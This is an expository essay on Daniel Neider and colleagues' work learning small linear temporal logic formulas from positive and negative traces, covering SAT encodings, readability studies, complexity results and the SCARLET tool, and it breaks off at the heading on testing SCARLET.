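# Daniel Neider's work on learning temporal logic formulas from examples

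## Why learn a small temporal formula?

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran present an algorithm for making sense of recorded executions of a system. An engineer sorts the recordings into good and bad ones, and the algorithm returns a formula that is true of every good one and false of every bad one. The formula is in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about how a system behaves over time. Neider and Gavran look for the smallest such formula because they want the engineer to be able to read it. They assume that smaller formulas are easier to read, an assumption other researchers have since tested.

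### Traces and formulas

The algorithm works on traces. To make one, the engineer first picks some atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "node 1 has committed". A trace lists which of them hold at each step of one execution. For example, with propositions p and q, {p}{q}∅{p,q}∅{p,q} is a trace of six steps. Only p holds at the first step, only q at the second, neither at the third and fifth, and both at the fourth and sixth.

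LTL has the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), plus operators that refer to later steps.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next step | X green: the light is green one step from now |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step | F green: the light is green at some point |
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬collision: the robots never collide |
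| p U q ("until") | q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it | closed U paid: the gate stays closed until somebody pays, and somebody does pay |

Operators nest, and one works out their values from the inside outwards. Neider (2019), in slides also titled *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, does this for X(p ∧ q) on the six-step trace above, writing 1 for true and 0 for false:

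| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | {p} | {q} | ∅ | {p,q} | ∅ | {p,q} |
| p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p ∧ q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X(p ∧ q) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each entry in the bottom row equals the entry one step to the right in the row above. The last entry is 0 because there is no next step. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0, so this trace does not satisfy X(p ∧ q).

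Neider and Gavran's 2018 paper deals with infinite traces that eventually repeat a loop forever, which suit systems that never stop. The method also works on finite traces, which most later work uses. LTL interpreted over finite traces is called LTLf.

### The learning problem

The input is a sample, which consists of a finite set of positive traces and a finite set of negative traces, with no trace in both. A formula is consistent with the sample if every positive trace satisfies it and no negative trace does. Neider and Gavran measure the size of a formula by counting its distinct subformulas, so X(p ∧ q) has size 4 (p, q, p ∧ q and the whole formula). The task is to compute a consistent formula of the smallest size. The formula must classify every example correctly, whereas most machine learning tolerates a few errors on the training data. If several formulas tie for smallest, Neider and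 Gavran accept any of them, even if their meanings differ.

Without the demand for a small formula the problem is easy, and the easy answer is useless. Take any positive trace u and any negative trace v. They differ somewhere, so find the first step at which they do and write down exactly which propositions hold in u at that step, with as many X operators in front as it takes to get there. Call the result φ(u,v). It is true of u and false of v. Now combine the pieces:

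OR over all positive u of ( AND over all negative v of φ(u,v) )

Each positive trace satisfies all of its own pieces, so it makes its own AND true. A negative trace fails at least one piece in every AND. This construction therefore gives a consistent formula for any sample.

A toy case shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a server receives requests (r) and sends answers (a). Two executions are good, {r}∅{a} and ∅{r}{a}, and one is bad, {r}∅∅, where the answer never comes. The recipe gives

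XX(a ∧ ¬r) ∨ (¬r ∧ ¬a)

which has nine subformulas. It accepts the new trace ∅{r}∅, in which a request again goes unanswered, and it rejects {r}∅∅{a}, in which the answer merely arrives one step later than before. The formula has memorised the sample, which is what people in machine learning call overfitting. It also gets worse with more data, since a hundred positive and a hundred negative traces need ten thousand pieces. The smallest consistent formula for the toy sample is F a, "an answer eventually comes", with two subformulas, and it handles both new traces sensibly.

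F a may still not be what the server's designer intended. G(r → F a), "every request eventually gets an answer", also fits the three traces, but it has five subformulas, so the algorithm returns the smaller F a. In an execution with no requests and no answers, G(r → F a) is true and F a is false.

### The case for small formulas

Neider and Gavran begin with an engineer who has many executions and no explanation for them. This happens in debugging, especially of distributed systems, and in reverse engineering malware or modernising old software. They give two reasons for writing the explanation in LTL. Logical formulas are often concise and fairly easy to understand, and many engineers already know LTL because it is, along with a branching-time relative, the de facto standard for temporal properties. They seek a formula of minimal size because they believe larger formulas are generally harder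 to understand, though they offer no experiment to support this.

Their algorithm can also return further consistent formulas after the first, so that the engineer has several candidate explanations to compare.

Learned formulas can also serve as the formal specifications that verification tools check systems against, which somebody otherwise has to write. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck, and survey learning from examples as a way around it. Checking a system against the wrong formula gives a worthless guarantee, so here too somebody ought to read the formula before relying on it.

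It seems to me that the argument gives two separate reasons to prefer small formulas, and the toy example supports only the first. A small formula is too short to encode each trace separately, so it has to describe something the traces share, whether or not anyone reads it. The second reason, that people understand small formulas, is a claim about people, which the example doesn't support.

Roy's doctoral thesis, *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification* (2024), which Neider supervised, makes the fullest argument for readability in this line of work. Roy sets eight common LTLf formulas beside English translations and equivalent finite automata, the state diagrams that earlier learners produced. One can often translate a formula almost word by word, with "always" for G and "eventually" for F, whereas the automata soon need several states with different roles. Formulas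 can also be far shorter. For "whenever p holds, q holds n steps later", the formula grows in proportion to n, while the smallest deterministic automaton needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ states. However, Roy calls interpretability "highly subjective", knows of no established measure for comparing the two formalisms, and leaves studies with human readers outside the scope of the thesis.

### Doing without templates

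Before 2018, most learners of temporal formulas needed the user to supply a template, a formula with blanks such as G(… → F …), and only had to find propositions for the blanks. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) mention two early tools, Perracotta and Javert, that look for fixed patterns in program runs, such as two events in strict alternation. Researchers working on signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with real-valued signals and time bounds, also mostly relied on templates or restricted themselves to a narrow part of the logic. A template works when the engineer already suspects what kind of rule is involved, which is often not the case with an unexplained bug.

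Neider and Gavran say that, to the best of their knowledge, their algorithm is the first to learn unrestricted LTL formulas without templates from the user. Bathie and colleagues describe Texada, a tool from 2015, as the first to support all LTLf formulas. I think both claims are right, because Texada relies on the user to write a template. The template can have any shape, and Texada searches a log for ways to fill its blanks. Neider and Gavran's algorithm finds the shape too, and an engineer who knows something about the shape can still add that as a constraint.

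This freedom means the reader may get a formula of a kind they have never seen before. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) restricts the form of its formulas for this reason. It describes ASQ-IT, an interface through which laypeople ask about the behaviour of a trained agent. Its designers note that engineers struggle with general LTL and that many real specifications fall into a few similar patterns, so they offer drop-down menus for filling in a restricted pattern.

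### Can people read the formulas?

The first detailed study of how people misunderstand LTL grew out of a research colloquium that two of its four investigators attended. A roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed. For the study, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues ran four rounds of surveys over two years. They used the first, with 90 students, to collect likely misconceptions. In the later rounds, they asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas, and to judge whether a trace satisfies a formula. The propositions were simple, such as a red light being on.

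*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added LTLf and new groups of people. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies. The questions varied between groups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Who answered | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
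| 2022 | 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 2022 | 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Follow-up | 22 students in a course using LTLf, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| Follow-up | 18 students in the same course, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| Follow-up | 24 people reached through an LTLf symposium | 20% | 34% |
| Follow-up | 31 novices, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| Follow-up | 24 students in the novices' course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

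Many of the mistakes involved "until." In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students, and nine of the eleven who thought aloud, thought p U q could hold even if q never happened. Others thought p must stop being true once q starts. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues point out in *Eventually, Understanding* (2026) that ordinary English encourages this second reading. In their example, if a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination, people assume that the motor then goes off, though the formula does not require it.

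Another common mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that has none. Red → XXX Red applies only at the first step, but some people, including researchers, read it as a rule for every step. And eight answers to G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ XX Red)) said the light blinks forever, which is true only if it comes on in the first or second step. The formula also holds if the light never comes on.

These formulas are small. Neider and Gavran measure size by the number of distinct subformulas, so Red → XXX Red has size 5, the blinking formula has size 8, and p U q has size 3. A solver can minimise this number, but whether a reader understands the resulting formula also depends on the reader.

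Specialists also make mistakes with temporal formulas. Roy's thesis opens with a robot that fetches coffee through doors d1 and d2, and gives the formula F((¬d1 ∨ ¬d2) → GX(¬coffee)) as meaning that if the robot ever finds a door closed, it never gets coffee afterwards. The formula is much weaker. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a single moment with both doors open satisfies the formula, whether or not the robot gets coffee. To match the English sentence, the formula should start with G instead of F.

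Still, Greenman and colleagues conclude that people in the 2022 study generally read formulas well and made more of their errors in writing them. This helps Neider and Gavran's case, since a learner writes the formula and leaves the person the easier task of reading it. The study has clear limits. Nearly all the students came from one course at one university, and everybody answered abstract questions without a solver to consult or a system they cared about.

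*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a harsher result. The study asked 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods, to check plans for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They could answer yes, no because some such plans lose, or no because no plan can meet the specification. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correct answer was yes for half of the specifications in the pool, so a person who always answered yes could expect to score 50%.

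People did tend to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Showing people a raw formula, an indented English version or a decision tree made no significant difference, though they preferred the English. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim interpretability for temporal logic specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

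In the study by Siu and colleagues, complexity did not significantly predict errors. I would not rely heavily on this in the argument about size, because the specifications ran from 17 to 49 symbols, so none was really short. Siu and colleagues also report a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex specifications, which stronger effects may have masked. For comparison, the formula Neider shows for a fault in a leader election, the main worked example of the 2018 research, has four subformulas.

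In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by having them learn actively. Accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which was better than in the earlier experiment. But it did not differ significantly between people who learned actively, people who also got feedback, and people who did neither.

More recent work mostly tries to avoid asking people to read the formula. Prasad and colleagues take two candidate formulas, generate traces that satisfy one but not the other, and ask a person to sort the traces into acceptable and unacceptable. Their participants knew essentially no LTL. The median participant classified 8 traces when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, also have the user classify traces, because non-experts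 cannot be expected to judge whether a learned formula captures what they meant. This is a noticeable shift of emphasis from Roy's 2024 thesis, although Roy and Huang tested their method with a simulated user. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats the difficulty of judging a formula as central when language models write the formulas. It proposes a short explanation that ties each part of the formula to a part of the original requirement, possibly with a timeline drawing.

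Neider and Gavran could reply that they only need small formulas to be easier than large ones, and none of these experiments shows otherwise. They could also say that their engineer has an easier task than Siu's participants, who had to think about every plan a specification permits. Greenman and colleagues gave participants a task closer to the engineer's, and the researchers who took part in their 2022 study read formulas correctly about 85% of the time.

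The best reply, I think, is that the engineer can read the formula alongside the labelled traces, which it is guaranteed to agree with. Someone who misreads an "until" has a fair chance of noticing the mistake if the sample contains a positive trace that contradicts the misreading. Siu and colleagues themselves recommend showing people specifications together with example executions, and giving them several specifications to choose from. Neider and Gavran's algorithm starts from example executions and can produce several formulas on request. But none of these experiments gave an engineer a learned formula along with the traces behind it, so we can only guess how much the traces would help.

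## Finding a smallest formula with a SAT solver

Neider and Gavran find a smallest consistent formula by trying sizes in increasing order. Their Algorithm 1 starts at n = 1 and encodes whether a consistent LTL formula with n subformulas exists as a formula of propositional logic, which has no temporal operators. It passes this formula to a SAT solver, a program that finds true/false values satisfying a propositional formula or shows that none exist. If none exist, the algorithm adds one to n and tries again. Otherwise, it constructs an LTL formula from these values and stops.

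Propositional satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input, but in practice modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. The loop always ends because every sample has at least one consistent formula, the overfitted one that lists the differences between traces. The size of that formula is an upper limit on n.

### Describing a formula nobody has found yet

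A SAT solver works only with true and false, so the encoding has to describe an LTL formula through yes-or-no facts. The syntax tree of (p U G q) ∨ F G q has the main operator at the top and the parts it applies to below. It has eight nodes because G q appears twice. Drawing G q once, with both U and F pointing to it, leaves six nodes, one for each distinct subformula. This graph is called a syntax DAG (directed acyclic graph). Neider and Roy note that the tree can have exponentially more nodes than the graph.

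Neider and Gavran number the nodes so that the whole formula gets the highest number and every child has a lower number than its parent. For the example, this gives:

| Node | Label | Left child | Right child | Subformula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | – | – | q |
| 2 | p | – | – | p |
| 3 | G | 1 | – | G q |
| 4 | F | 3 | – | F G q |
| 5 | U | 2 | 3 | p U G q |
| 6 | ∨ | 5 | 4 | (p U G q) ∨ F G q |

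The encoding has one variable for every entry that such a table could contain:

- x(i,λ) is true if node i has the label λ, which is an atomic proposition or one of the eight operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U.
- l(i,j) is true if node j is the left child of node i.
- r(i,j) is true if node j is the right child of node i.

In the example, x(5,U), l(5,2) and r(5,3) are all true. Constraints make sure that the values describe a well-formed formula. Every node has exactly one label, and every node except node 1 has exactly one left child and one right child. Node 1 has no lower-numbered node to point to, so its label must be a proposition. Operators such as ¬ take only one argument, so the algorithm ignores their right child.

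Engineers can also add their own constraints on the formula's shape here. For example, requiring x(n,G) to be true restricts the search to formulas that begin with "always".

### Tying the formula to the traces

So far the solver could pick any formula of size n. To bring in the sample, Neider and Gavran use the kind of table that showed the values of X(p ∧ q) on a six-step trace, with a row for each subformula and a column for each step. Every entry becomes a variable. For each trace, y(i,t) stands for the truth of subformula i at step t, and further constraints make each row follow from the rows of its children:

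| If node i is | and its children are | then at every step t |
|---|---|---|
| the proposition p | – | y(i,t) is true exactly when p holds at step t of the trace |
| ¬ | j | y(i,t) is the opposite of y(j,t) |
| ∧ | j and k | y(i,t) is true exactly when y(j,t) and y(k,t) both are |
| X | j | y(i,t) equals y(j,t+1) |
| U | j and k | y(i,t) is true exactly when y(k,s) is true at some step s from t onwards and y(j,·) is true at every step from t up to s, not counting s |

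The last requirement is that y(n,0), the value of the whole formula (node n) at step 0, is true for every positive trace and false for every negative one. The solver has to choose the formula and fill in the tables for all the traces at once, which it can do only if the formula is consistent with the sample.

The approach borrows from bounded model checking, which uses a SAT solver to look for faulty executions up to a fixed length. It also builds on Neider's earlier work on learning minimal automata.

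Each infinite trace consists of a finite beginning u followed by a finite loop v that repeats forever. Whether an LTL formula holds at a step depends only on the present and the future, and these are the same at any step in the loop as they are one lap later. The formula's truth values therefore repeat too, so y variables are needed only for u and one copy of v.

Gavran's *samples2LTL* gives an example in the file format of their tool. The line 1,1;1,0;0,1::1 describes two propositions over three stored steps, and the final 1 means that the loop begins at step 1. Both propositions hold at step 0. After that, the first holds at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the second at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. Step 2 is the last stored step and loops back to step 1, so "next, the first proposition" is true at step 2.

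The encoding of "until" also has to account for the loop. If q holds only at an earlier position in the loop, p must hold from the current position to the end of the loop and then from its start until q holds. The 2018 paper's constraint for this seems to contain a slip. When q holds at the current position in the loop, the printed definition requires p at every position in the loop, even though p U q is already true. Treating the set of positions in between as empty in that case fixes the definition.

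On finite traces there is no loop, and "until" looks no further than the end.

### A small example

Suppose p is the only proposition. In the positive trace p holds only at the second step, and in the negative trace it never holds. The positive trace needs three stored steps: ∅, {p} and a final ∅ that repeats. The negative trace needs one, a repeating ∅.

When n = 1, the only possible formula is p. It is false at step 0 of the positive trace, where the encoding requires it to be true, so the solver reports that no solution exists.

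At n = 2, node 1 is p and node 2 applies an operator to it. An operator with two arguments can use node 1 for both, which gives eight candidates:

| Formula | Positive trace | Negative trace | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬p | true | true | no |
| X p | true | false | yes |
| F p | true | false | yes |
| G p | false | false | no |
| p → p | true | true | no |
| p ∧ p, p ∨ p, p U p | false | false | no |

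Both X p and F p fit, and the solver may return either. Now add a second positive trace, in which p holds only at the third step. X p is false on it, because p does not hold at the second step, and F p is the only formula of size 2 left. These are the y values for F p on the first positive trace:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 (repeats forever) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1: p | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Node 2: F p | 1 | 1 | 0 |

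F p is true at steps 0 and 1 because p holds at step 1. It is false at step 2 because p does not hold then or later. Consistency depends only on the entry at step 0, which is 1.

With the original two traces, the encoding for n = 2 has 28 variables: 18 for labels, two for children and eight for truth values. A person can check this case by hand, but as formulas get longer, there are soon too many candidates to do so.

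### Minimality and cost

The first formula the algorithm finds is a smallest one because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. When the solver reports that no formula of a given size fits the examples, it has proved this rather than given up searching.

The constraints do not force the formula to use all n nodes, so a solution at n could describe a smaller formula with some nodes left over. The algorithm still returns a smallest formula, because it would have found any smaller one in an earlier round.

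In Neider and Gavran's analysis, the encoding has on the order of n² + n|S| variables, where |S| is the size of the sample, meaning the total number of stored steps in all its traces. The total length of the encoding is on the order of

n² + n³ · (sum over all traces of |uv|³)

where |uv| is the number of stored steps in a trace. The cubes come from "until", whose constraint involves three nodes and three positions. So doubling the number of traces roughly doubles the encoding, but doubling the length of every trace can multiply it by eight, and so can doubling n.

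This counts only the work of writing the problem down, and solving it can take far longer. In their 2019 slides, Neider and Gavran say they strongly suspect that deciding whether a consistent formula of size n exists is NP-hard, but have no proof. Others have since published several papers on the problem's complexity.

Other researchers quickly adopted the encoding. Neider and Roy describe several learners that also encode the shape of the formula separately from its meaning on the traces. One of them, by Camacho and McIlraith, starts from alternating automata and reaches almost the same constraints. Riener's *Exact Synthesis of LTL Properties from Traces* splits the search by the shape of the graph and reports a twentyfold improvement in running time. Later papers usually call the 2018 tool FLIE. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) uses this name and attributes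 FLIE's guarantee of minimality to the size-by-size loop.

### Joining small formulas in a decision tree

Neider and Gavran considered Algorithm 1 too slow for realistic samples, so they added Algorithm 2, which doesn't guarantee a smallest formula. It runs Algorithm 1 on a few traces at a time and collects the resulting formulas, which they call LTL primitives. It continues until every pair of a positive and a negative trace has a primitive that is true of the positive trace and false of the negative one.

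It then evaluates every primitive on every trace, turning each trace into a row of ones and zeros with a positive or negative label. This is the usual input for learning a decision tree, which classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. Here, each question is whether the trace satisfies a certain primitive. Because the primitives separate every pair, no positive trace has the same row as a negative one, so some tree must classify the whole sample correctly. Learners often prune a tree to avoid overfitting and accept some errors on the sample, but Neider and Gavran turn pruning off because they want a tree that makes none.

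They describe two ways of choosing the small subsets:

- Strategy α draws k positive and k negative traces at random. After each round it raises the chance of drawing traces that the primitives have so far misclassified. In theory it might never finish, but in their experiments it always did.
- Strategy β draws k pairs that no primitive separates yet, learns a formula that separates them, and crosses off all the pairs this formula separates. It stops when no pairs remain.

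To turn a tree back into a formula, one joins the answers along each path to "positive" with "and", and joins the paths with "or". The paper shows a tree learned from traces of the pattern G(p₁ → G p₀), "once p₁ holds, p₀ holds from then on". The resulting formula is

[G(p₁ → p₀) ∧ (¬p₁ U G p₀)] ∨ [G(p₁ → p₀) ∧ ¬(¬p₁ U G p₀) ∧ ¬F p₁]

This formula is logically equivalent to the pattern, but it has 14 distinct subformulas where the pattern has five. The tree's first question, G(p₁ → p₀), is redundant because either of the other two conditions for a positive answer implies it. Neider and Gavran argue that such results remain readable because people find the rule-like structure of decision trees easy to follow, but they did not test this with readers. In this example, a reader would have to work out how three temporal formulas interact to find a property that can be stated in one short sentence.

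### The 2018 experiments

Neider and Gavran compared the two algorithms on 192 synthetic samples. They used nine formula patterns common in practice, such as "p₀ never holds" and "p₀ holds until p₁ does, if p₁ ever does". For each sample, they generated random traces and sorted them by whether the traces satisfied the pattern. Each trace had ten stored steps and included an extra proposition, irrelevant to the pattern, as noise. The samples ranged in size from 50 to 5,000.

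Algorithm 1 often timed out once the sample size exceeded about 2,000, though the threshold varied. If "size" here means the total number of stored steps, as Neider and Gavran define it, a sample of 2,000 contains only about 200 traces.

Algorithm 2 did much better, and worked best with strategy α and k = 3, which became the default:

| Strategy | k | Timeouts (of 192) | Average time, in seconds | Average number of nodes in the tree |
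|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 3 | 0 | 21.00 | 3.05 |
| α | 6 | 4 | 35.28 | 1.47 |
| α | 10 | 8 | 42.72 | 1.20 |
| β | 3 | 4 | 30.92 | 1.37 |
| β | 6 | 12 | 48.46 | 1.19 |
| β | 10 | 21 | 48.11 | 1.06 |

According to the extended version of the paper, the averages exclude runs that timed out, so the default's lead in speed is, if anything, larger than it looks.

The last column shows the default's drawback. With larger subsets, the tree often has only one question, which means that one primitive classifies the entire sample. The default produces bigger trees but takes less time. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from Algorithm 1. About 70% were the same size, and a few were four times as large.

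Even with small subsets, Neider and Gavran often found the original pattern among the primitives, and they conclude that a few traces were enough to characterise these samples. This may be partly because they generated the traces randomly. Random traces differ in many ways, so a wrong formula soon fails on one of them. Recordings of a real system are likely to be more alike, so a few of them might rule out fewer wrong formulas.

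The patterns are also short, with between two and nine distinct subformulas as written. The experiments therefore show how the algorithms handle more traces, but little about how they handle larger formulas.

### Explaining a leader election in ZooKeeper

Neider and Gavran took a realistic test case from Apache ZooKeeper, software that coordinates the machines, or nodes, in a distributed system. The nodes have to elect a leader. Each has a numerical ID and starts by proposing itself to the others. A node that receives a message from a candidate with a higher ID supports that candidate instead. When a node learns that a candidate has a majority, it waits a fixed time for further messages and then commits to that candidate permanently. It tells the other nodes, and any node that has not yet committed commits to the same candidate.

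Messages can arrive late, which sometimes leads to an inconsistent result. Neider and Gavran compare two schedules for three nodes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. In one, all three nodes commit to node 2 as leader. In the other, which an automated testing method had found, they commit to different leaders. Nodes commit as quickly as they can and discard later messages, including ones that would have changed their choice of leader.

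A schedule fixes the order of some events and leaves the order of others open. Neider and Gavran generated 20 traces from each schedule by putting its events in different orders that it allows. They wanted a formula that describes the inconsistency, so they used the inconsistent traces as the positive examples.

They used twelve atomic propositions. Nine have the form recv(i,j), meaning "node j has received a message from node i", and three have the form comm(i), meaning "node i has committed to a leader". They left out which leader a node commits to so that the algorithm could not return the useless explanation that node 1 committed to node 1 while node 2 committed to node 2.

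On these 40 traces, Algorithm 1 returned

¬recv(2,1) U comm(1)

In the inconsistent schedule, node 1 receives no message from node 2 until node 1 has committed to a leader. In the consistent one, node 2's proposal reaches node 1 in time and node 1 gives way. The formula captures this difference, so an engineer can see from it that the inconsistency arose because node 1 did not wait long enough.

Neider and Gavran add that the inconsistency is not a bug in ZooKeeper's broadcast protocol, which the election serves. A leader without majority support cannot do anything in the later phases, so the protocol tolerates a split at this stage. They also say the experiment took significant manual work and practical use would need more automation.

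Some of that work involved picking the two schedules and choosing propositions that were informative without giving the answer away, and these decisions shaped the answer. Since all 40 traces come from two schedules, any formula that distinguishes the two is consistent with the sample. The result explains why this election went wrong when the other did not. Finding out whether inconsistent elections in general have the same cause would require traces from many more schedules.

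## Reaching larger formulas

The formula Neider and Gavran found for the ZooKeeper election has only four distinct subformulas. Longer formulas are harder to find because the number of candidates grows so quickly. With two propositions and the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, there are about 119,000 formulas with eight nodes in their syntax tree and about 40 billion with fifteen. (From here on, size means the number of syntax-tree nodes unless stated otherwise.)

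### Why the search is hard

A good algorithm need not try every candidate, but probably no algorithm is fast on every sample. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) gave the first proofs of this in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, and they thank Neider for introducing them to the problem. They show that deciding whether a sample has a consistent formula of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for very restricted formulas, such as those built only from X and ∧ or only from F and ∧. A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which would prove that P = NP.

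Their proof for X and ∧ starts from set cover, a classic NP-complete problem. Suppose a firm wants to hire as few people as possible who together have all the skills it needs. Make a positive trace with one step per applicant, in which p always holds. Then make one negative trace per skill, in which p fails at the steps of the applicants who have that skill. A formula that uses only X and ∧ and is true of the positive trace can only state that p holds at certain steps. To be false of the negative trace for welding, it must check the step of somebody who can weld. A consistent formula therefore picks a team with every skill. Each extra check adds two nodes, so the smallest formula gives the smallest team. (One more negative trace, which differs from the positive one only at an added last step, makes every formula reach the end, so that all of them need the same number of X operators.)

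*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) covers every combination of F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without negation. For a fixed set of propositions, the problem is NP-complete if the allowed operators include any of the pairs X and ∧, X and ∨, F and ∧, or G and ∨, even with two or three propositions. Otherwise it is easy. Some cases become easier if the formula only has to be close to the smallest size. For X and ∧, a fast algorithm can guarantee a formula at most three times the smallest size, which corrects a more pessimistic claim in the 2021 paper. For F and ∧, no fast algorithm can guarantee a formula within any constant factor of the smallest size when the number of propositions is unlimited, unless P = NP.

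Neither paper deals with "until". Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, include it and show that the problem is NP-complete whichever two-argument operators the formulas may use. Like Neider and Gavran, they count distinct subformulas and use infinite traces that end in a loop, so their result confirms the suspicion in the 2019 slides that the problem is NP-hard. They also show that fixing in advance how many two-argument operators a formula may contain makes the problem easy. The difficulty therefore comes from combining subformulas, and stacking X, F and G adds little.

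### How SCARLET works

SCARLET, a tool by Ritam Raha, Rajarshi Roy, Nathanaël Fijalkow and Neider, gives up the guarantee of a smallest formula in return for speed. It collects many simple temporal formulas, then combines them with "and" and "or". *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2022) explains this method with the example of a robot that should collect waste from an office (o) and then empty it into a container (c). The robot can also be in a hallway (h) or a wet area (w).

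| Trace | Label | F(o ∧ FX c) | G ¬w | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h h h h o h c h | positive | true | true | true |
| h h h h c h o h h | negative | false | true | false |
| h h h h h o w c h h h | negative | true | false | false |
| h h h h h w o w c w w | negative | true | false | false |

F(o ∧ FX c) means the robot visits the office and, at some later step, the container. G ¬w means it never enters the wet area. Each formula misclassifies at least one negative trace, but their conjunction is consistent with the sample.

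The formula XXXX o, "the robot is in the office at the fifth step", is also consistent with these four traces, so SCARLET would not need the conjunction. XXXX o has five nodes instead of ten, and SCARLET would find it earlier. A second positive trace with the office visit at a different time would rule it out.

SCARLET first collects simple formulas called directed formulas, which fix the order in which conditions occur. Each condition is a conjunction of propositions or negated propositions, and X and F set how far apart the conditions are. For example, F((p ∧ q) ∧ FXX ¬p) means that p and q hold together at some step and that p fails at least two steps later. F p ∧ F q is not directed because it leaves the order open, but it is equivalent to F(p ∧ F q) ∨ F(q ∧ F p), which joins two directed formulas, one for each order. Raha and colleagues prove that every formula built from F, X, ∧ and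 ∨ has an equivalent of this kind.

SCARLET generates directed formulas in increasing order of length plus width, starting with length 1 and width 1. Length is the number of conditions, and width is the largest number of propositions in one condition. SCARLET lengthens a formula by adding a condition at the end, and it makes wider formulas by merging two of the same shape. For example, it merges X(a ∧ X b) and X(b ∧ X c) into X((a ∧ b) ∧ X(b ∧ c)).

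SCARLET keeps a table of the steps at which each directed formula's last condition can be met in each trace. In the robot's positive trace, F o ends at the fifth step. To add c, SCARLET looks up where c holds after that, which is at the seventh step. This gives F(o ∧ XX c), "the container exactly two steps after the office", and F(o ∧ FX c), among others, all ending at the seventh step. In the first negative trace, no c follows the o, so these formulas have no end position and the trace does not satisfy them.

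SCARLET can therefore evaluate a longer formula from the entry for the shorter one, and it never builds an extension that fails on every trace. (The paper's written definition of the table also includes later steps, at which the formula is already true. The pseudocode only works with the exact end positions.)

To obtain formulas with G ("always"), SCARLET swaps the positive and negative traces, searches for directed formulas again and negates what it finds. In the robot example, F w is true of two of the three original negative traces and false of the original positive one, so its negation, G ¬w, is true of the positive trace and false of those two negative ones.

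**Boolean set cover.** SCARLET now has to combine the formulas it has collected into a consistent one. Raha and colleagues call this problem Boolean set cover. If every available formula is false of all the negative traces, "and" is no use, and what remains is ordinary set cover. Since that is already NP-complete, SCARLET uses a greedy method, which scores each formula φ:

score(φ) = (number of traces φ classifies correctly) / (√|φ| + 1)

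Here |φ| is the size of φ. Raha and colleagues chose the square root by experiment, to keep size from counting too much. In the robot example, G ¬w classifies three of the four traces correctly and scores 3/(√3 + 1), or about 1.10. F(o ∧ FX c) classifies two correctly and scores about 0.58.

SCARLET takes the five formulas with the highest scores and joins each to every formula in the collection, once with "and" and once with "or". If a result is consistent, SCARLET has an answer. Otherwise it adds the best results to the collection, provided they score higher than the formulas they came from, and repeats the process.

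SCARLET alternates between generating formulas and combining them. When it finds a consistent formula, it stores that formula and then searches only for smaller ones. This makes it an anytime algorithm, meaning the user can stop it at any point and take the best formula found so far. Algorithm 1 from 2018 returns no formula until it finishes.

Neider and Roy attribute SCARLET's speed to building and evaluating formulas in a single process, whereas general-purpose solvers use search techniques not designed for temporal formulas.

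### What SCARLET cannot find

SCARLET has no "until", and it cannot put F inside G or G inside F. It therefore cannot express G(r → F a), "every request eventually gets an answer", one of the most familiar kinds of specification. It also cannot express ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), the formula that explained the ZooKeeper election. SCARLET could still find a different formula that distinguishes the election traces.

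Raha and colleagues prove that if a consistent formula without such nesting exists, their algorithm finds one. However, the proof assumes that the greedy step considers every formula in the collection. In SCARLET, it considers only the best five, so it may miss a combination that exists.

### Testing SCARLET

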